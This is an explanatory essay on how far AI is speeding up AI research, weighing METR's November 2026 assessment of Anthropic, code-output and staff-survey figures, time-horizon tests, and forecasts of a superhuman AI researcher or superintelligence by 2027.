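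Erdil's 20% is high for a sceptic. In an August 2025 METR survey, the median expert gave the same probability to a milder outcome, a tripling of the growth rate of effective compute by 2029. The median superforecaster gave it 8%. Superforecasters have since proved too cautious about AI, and Naam admits that he could be underestimating it too.

The economics blogger Noah Smith doubts that the disagreement matters so much. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), he says he has grown sceptical that AI safety discussions should centre on such an explosion. He had already written in his introduction to Naam's September article that the AI of 2040 would look godlike with or without one. That may be right, but governments and safety researchers could do far more to prepare in 14 years than in one.

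Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed that their probabilities weren't hugely different and that the world needs a serious plan either way. They differ much more about the coming year. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any game on the Steam store and control a robot that folds laundry at roughly human speed.

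## How much is AI speeding up AI research so far?

The best available estimate is that research at Anthropic progresses about 1.7 times as fast with AI as it would without it, although the true figure could be much higher or lower. Some other measures are far higher. Anthropic's engineers produced over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and its staff guessed in October that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster.

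All of these could be true. Besides writing code, researchers have to run experiments, find improvements and train a better model, and the slower steps hold up the rest. Evidence about the final step, training a better model, matters most for assessing an intelligence explosion, but it is harder to collect, and it is harder to tell whether AI, new staff or more chips caused the change.

### Counting code

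Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026. In the second quarter, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports that an October securities filing put the figures at over 90% for September and over 45 times for the third quarter.

If Anthropic counted code the same way each time, output per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter. Nothing suggests that research sped up nearly as much. Models may write longer code than people, and engineers now take on work they would not have done before. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. According to Anthropic, the engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years, but nobody would have spent that long on them.

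The quality of the code is also uncertain. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 and is now about as good. Project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic checks in a standard coding test, according to a March 2026 summary in METR's *Notes*.

METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues that the eightfold figure still implies that coding agents more than double what an Anthropic researcher achieves. A simplified calculation illustrates this kind of argument. If coding used to make up a third of a researcher's work, and output is proportional to the amount of code raised to the power 1/3, then eight times as much code doubles output, because the cube root of 8 is 2. If coding made up only a fifth of the work, the exponent would be 1/5 and output would rise by a factor of 1.5. With 45 times as much code,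 output would rise by a factor of 3.6 in the first case and 2.1 in the second.

Kwa assumes that each line is as useful and concise as a line from before 2025, which is doubtful. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

### Asking the staff

Anthropic's staff have given steadily higher estimates of how much AI helps them. In November 2025, the median estimate among heavy users was that AI doubled their productivity, and the mean was more than a tripling. In the LessWrong thread *wunan's Shortform*, wunan quotes these figures and does not believe them. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's best model, as they would with no AI. Anthropic asked only about projects staff would have worked on anyway, which excludes extra work like the 800 fixes, but it still expected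 the true gain to be somewhat lower.

The estimate of 12 times comes from informal emoji polls on Slack in October. METR treated it as very loose evidence, according to Brinsa. If staff always exaggerate by a similar amount, the rise from two to 12 is more informative than any single figure. But Anthropic asked different groups different questions, which could explain part of the rise.

Even an accurate answer would cover only a person's own work, not the company's progress. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI now lets them try far more of them. Those experiments still need chips and time to run, and many will produce no useful results.

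### Testing the models

METR estimates AI models' time horizons from a fixed set of mostly software tasks, so the results don't depend on anyone's impressions. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete tasks that take a person about four minutes, with a 50% success rate. At the same success rate, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached an hour and a half a year later, and Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year after that. The second increase was eightfold, or one doubling every four months. METR put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, close to the limit of what it could measure without new tasks.

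The forum post *METR Time Horizons* gives a slightly shorter doubling time of 3.5 months for recent models, or about tenfold growth a year. Its author warns that METR tests only coding, which AI companies concentrate on.

Longer time horizons show that AI could take over more of the research, but not that it has sped research up. Real research tasks also seem to be harder than the ones in the tests. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's agents finish 46% of the tasks from its researchers that would take a person two to four hours. That would be a time horizon of only a few hours, compared with at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview in METR's tests months earlier. The two figures come from different companies' models and different ways of judging success, but Naam found a similar gap between forecasts of time horizons and internal data.

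Anthropic has a test that is closer to AI research. Each new model gets code that trains a small AI model, and has to make that code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

This result is clearly superhuman, but the task suits AI unusually well because someone else has set the goal, the score is a single number, and each attempt is quick. The result doesn't imply that Claude can make Anthropic's own training 52 times faster, since engineers have presumably already found most of the easy speedups there.

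Anthropic also gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It scored solutions by how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power.

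Assuming the researchers each worked a 40-hour week, the agents spent ten times as many hours on the problem, at $22.50 an hour. The agents designed every experiment, although people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. But the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic deploys, and a research company would need it to. The experiment is good evidence that agents can search for solutions to a well-defined problem, and weaker evidence that what they find will be useful.

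Judgement is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the session turned out, compared the answers. It rated Opus 4.5's suggestion better than the researcher's 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. This suggests that Claude's judgement improved between November 2025 and April 2026. It doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong.

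### When AI made developers slower

In early 2025, METR ran a controlled trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

The trial is too old to show what AI does for programmers now. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, on large projects where they had more context than the models. METR has since collected newer data, mentioned in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and estimated that developers from the original trial now took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, though the uncertainty ranges for both estimates included no effect. These estimates probably understate the speedup, because many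 developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some withheld the tasks where they expected it to help most.

The original trial is still useful for judging surveys. Its developers thought they had saved 20% of their time, which would mean working 1.25 times as fast, but they actually took 19% longer, or worked 0.84 times as fast. They therefore overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff make the same error, their estimate of four times should be about 2.7, and their estimate of 12 times should be about eight. Nobody knows whether people who use much better tools every day make a smaller error or a larger one.

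A company could settle the question by making some of its researchers work without AI for a few months, but it would have little reason to accept the delay. METR has looked for other ways to measure the speedup. Amy Deng, for example, used 5,305 transcripts of METR's own staff working with Claude Code to estimate an upper limit on the time they saved.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment is the strongest evidence so far because METR examined whether the models themselves are improving faster. From 12 August to 29 October, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people studied Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews with its staff. They saw test scores for unreleased models, along with figures on training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*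 (2026). They didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's version gives more weight to coding and to work by agents, and thinks this makes it more relevant to a feedback loop. METR found that the score had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but the result depends on the method:

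| METR's estimate | Pace since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the tests | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement, using private evidence too | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would be no surprise) |

The interval in the top row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumptions about how hard the tests are. METR thought most of the alternative analyses fit the data about as well as its main one.

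METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, which would exaggerate the improvement since then, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. METR's overall judgement also covers only "well specified tasks", the kind that a computer or another model can grade, and progress on messier work could be slower.

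Anthropic's index has always been sensitive to such choices. *Over eight months of progress in two* shows that when Mythos Preview came out, the speed-up was either 1.86 or 4.28 times, depending on the start date chosen for the faster period. Using only the released models, one could also argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump, with the same pace before and after it. Mowshowitz thinks the scores of newer, unreleased models rule this out.

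A mixture of the two remains possible. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that the scores fit quite well with a jump at Mythos Preview, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. dprkay's best guess is that progress was about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and has only recently become twice as fast.

### Was it AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagree about AI's share, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

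The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024. The best scores on Epoch's index started rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, almost entirely because of OpenAI, which had begun large-scale training of models to reason step by step. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their pace roughly doubled, and nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic was getting the same benefit a year later. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because agents in 2024 weren't good enough.

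This would explain why the acceleration looks smaller when METR includes other companies' models, and it is consistent with METR's view that causes other than AI mattered in late 2025. It doesn't rule out METR's conclusion about the autumn of 2026, since a speed-up can start for one reason and continue for another. But that conclusion rests on evidence the public can't see.

The redactions cover most of METR's key evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He shared many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

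Readers therefore have to decide how far to trust METR. It took no payment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models, and the result went against what its team had expected. On the other hand, METR depends on companies for access, and it acknowledges that it could lose that access by criticising redactions. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague checked that person's work. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

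Anthropic's estimates from the same autumn also suggest a speedup. Mowshowitz cites the company's estimate of at least 1.5 times when it released Opus 5.5, and a later estimate of about 1.7 times. These aren't independent of METR's figure, because they draw on much of the same data. An overall speedup of 1.5 to 2 times seems most likely, with AI responsible for much of it by October.

METR found that AI still can't make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggest AI might soon do so. For now, AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people.

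### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has published many figures about how its researchers use AI, but no outside estimate of how much faster its models are improving. By mid-August 2026, its median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth were each using more than $7,000, or more than $1.75 million over a year of 250 working days.

Researchers at OpenAI were also running more experiments each than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. The company says it had more computing power too, so AI may not be the main cause. Smaller signs of change are that fewer researchers ask colleagues for technical help, and that one team has stopped holding help sessions so that it can work on other improvements. OpenAI thinks AI is meaningfully accelerating its research but doesn't expect overall progress to rise as fast as these measures.

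In a November follow-up, OpenAI added a version of the capabilities index for its own models. The index is a more useful measure than code or spending. If other companies published one, outsiders could see whether Anthropic is unusual.

Google seems to have disclosed less, though its parent company, Alphabet, says AI generates half of the company's new code. That is well below Anthropic's 90%, but the companies may count differently, and the share of code AI generates is a poor measure of the pace of research.

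### Is this faster than AI 2027?

The AI 2027 team calculated how much AI has sped up progress at Anthropic. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of that doubling, AI alone makes it about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concludes that this is five months ahead of the team's scenario.

The multipliers in AI 2027 aren't directly comparable with METR's measurement of how fast the models' overall abilities improved. They leave out growth in compute, which accounts for about half of all progress in the scenario. A multiplier of *m* therefore makes overall progress (1 + *m*)/2 times as fast, so overall progress that is 1.7 times as fast corresponds to a multiplier of 2.4.

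In the scenario, the multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027. By this simple conversion, a value of 2.4 in October 2026 would be roughly on schedule, not five months early, so the team presumably converted the figures differently. A five-month difference means little anyway, because the range for METR's original estimate was 1.3 to 3. But even being on schedule is notable, since the team had judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

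Lifland and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Before METR's assessment, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave only a 50% chance of one before 2029. That is a large shift to base mainly on one company's results, especially when so much of the evidence is secret.

### Superintelligence within a year?

Ajeya Cotra has gone further, arguing that a naive extrapolation from METR's assessment leads to superintelligence within a year. She calculates that doubling the overall pace of progress requires AI to make researchers' work roughly ten times as fast, meaning that each researcher gets through ten days of thinking, reading and coding in one day. This is a bigger gain than giving each researcher ten assistants, because ten people rarely achieve ten times as much as one, and Anthropic probably couldn't have achieved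 it by hiring any number of people. Her figure is close to the 12 times in the Slack polls, but those are so unreliable that the agreement could be a coincidence.

The extrapolation then assumes that the acceleration compounds, which Cotra considers a reasonable default expectation.

Simple arithmetic (not Cotra's own model) shows how this could take only a year. One unit here is the progress that Anthropic used to make in 12 months. If the company now takes six months per unit, and each unit doubles the pace again, the next units take six months, three months, six weeks and so on, and the whole series adds up to 12 months. If it takes two units to double the pace, the total is 24 months. The slower version fits the past year better, because Anthropic made about two units of progress while its pace doubled.

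AI's speed-up of research may not compound. Cotra explains that faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more to keep progress at its new pace. This may have happened in 2026. Between November 2025 and October 2026, staff estimates of their own speed-up rose from 2x to 12x, while METR's main analysis fits a single straight line to the index over the same period. If growing help from AI only cancels the growing difficulty, progress will stay at about twice its old pace.

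dprkay's reading, in which the pace rose from 1.5 to two times during 2026, would be evidence for compounding. But dprkay warns that the error bars are very large. Companies also keep replacing tests that have become too easy, which might make the index look straighter than the real trend.

The extrapolation would also be weaker if some of the acceleration didn't come from AI. New staff can speed up research, but better models don't increase the number of staff. Anthropic may also have gained a lot by devoting more of its training compute to reasoning, but it can't keep doubling that share.

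Cost could also become a problem. dprkay estimates that spending on AI by OpenAI's heaviest users doubled in about five weeks to $7,500 a day each. If the actual cost to the company is a tenth of that, each of them uses almost $190,000 of computing power a year, and three more doublings would bring that to $1.5 million. More efficient models would help, though perhaps only for a few months.

However, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. That is the best reason to take Cotra's extrapolation seriously. But the analysis of bottlenecks is among the parts that Anthropic redacted, and there may be obstacles that METR didn't foresee.

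Todd reached a similar date by extrapolating Anthropic's estimates of how much of its research Claude leads. He expects Claude to lead most of it by mid-2027 and perhaps nearly all of it by the end of that year. But the share rose from about 1% to 26% within a few months, and many curves fit such a short, steep rise.

The next few models should provide better evidence than any of these extrapolations. dprkay estimates the recent trend on Anthropic's index at about 29 points a year. At that pace, the company's best model would gain 14 to 15 points in six months. If the pace gradually doubled over that period, it would gain about 21 points.
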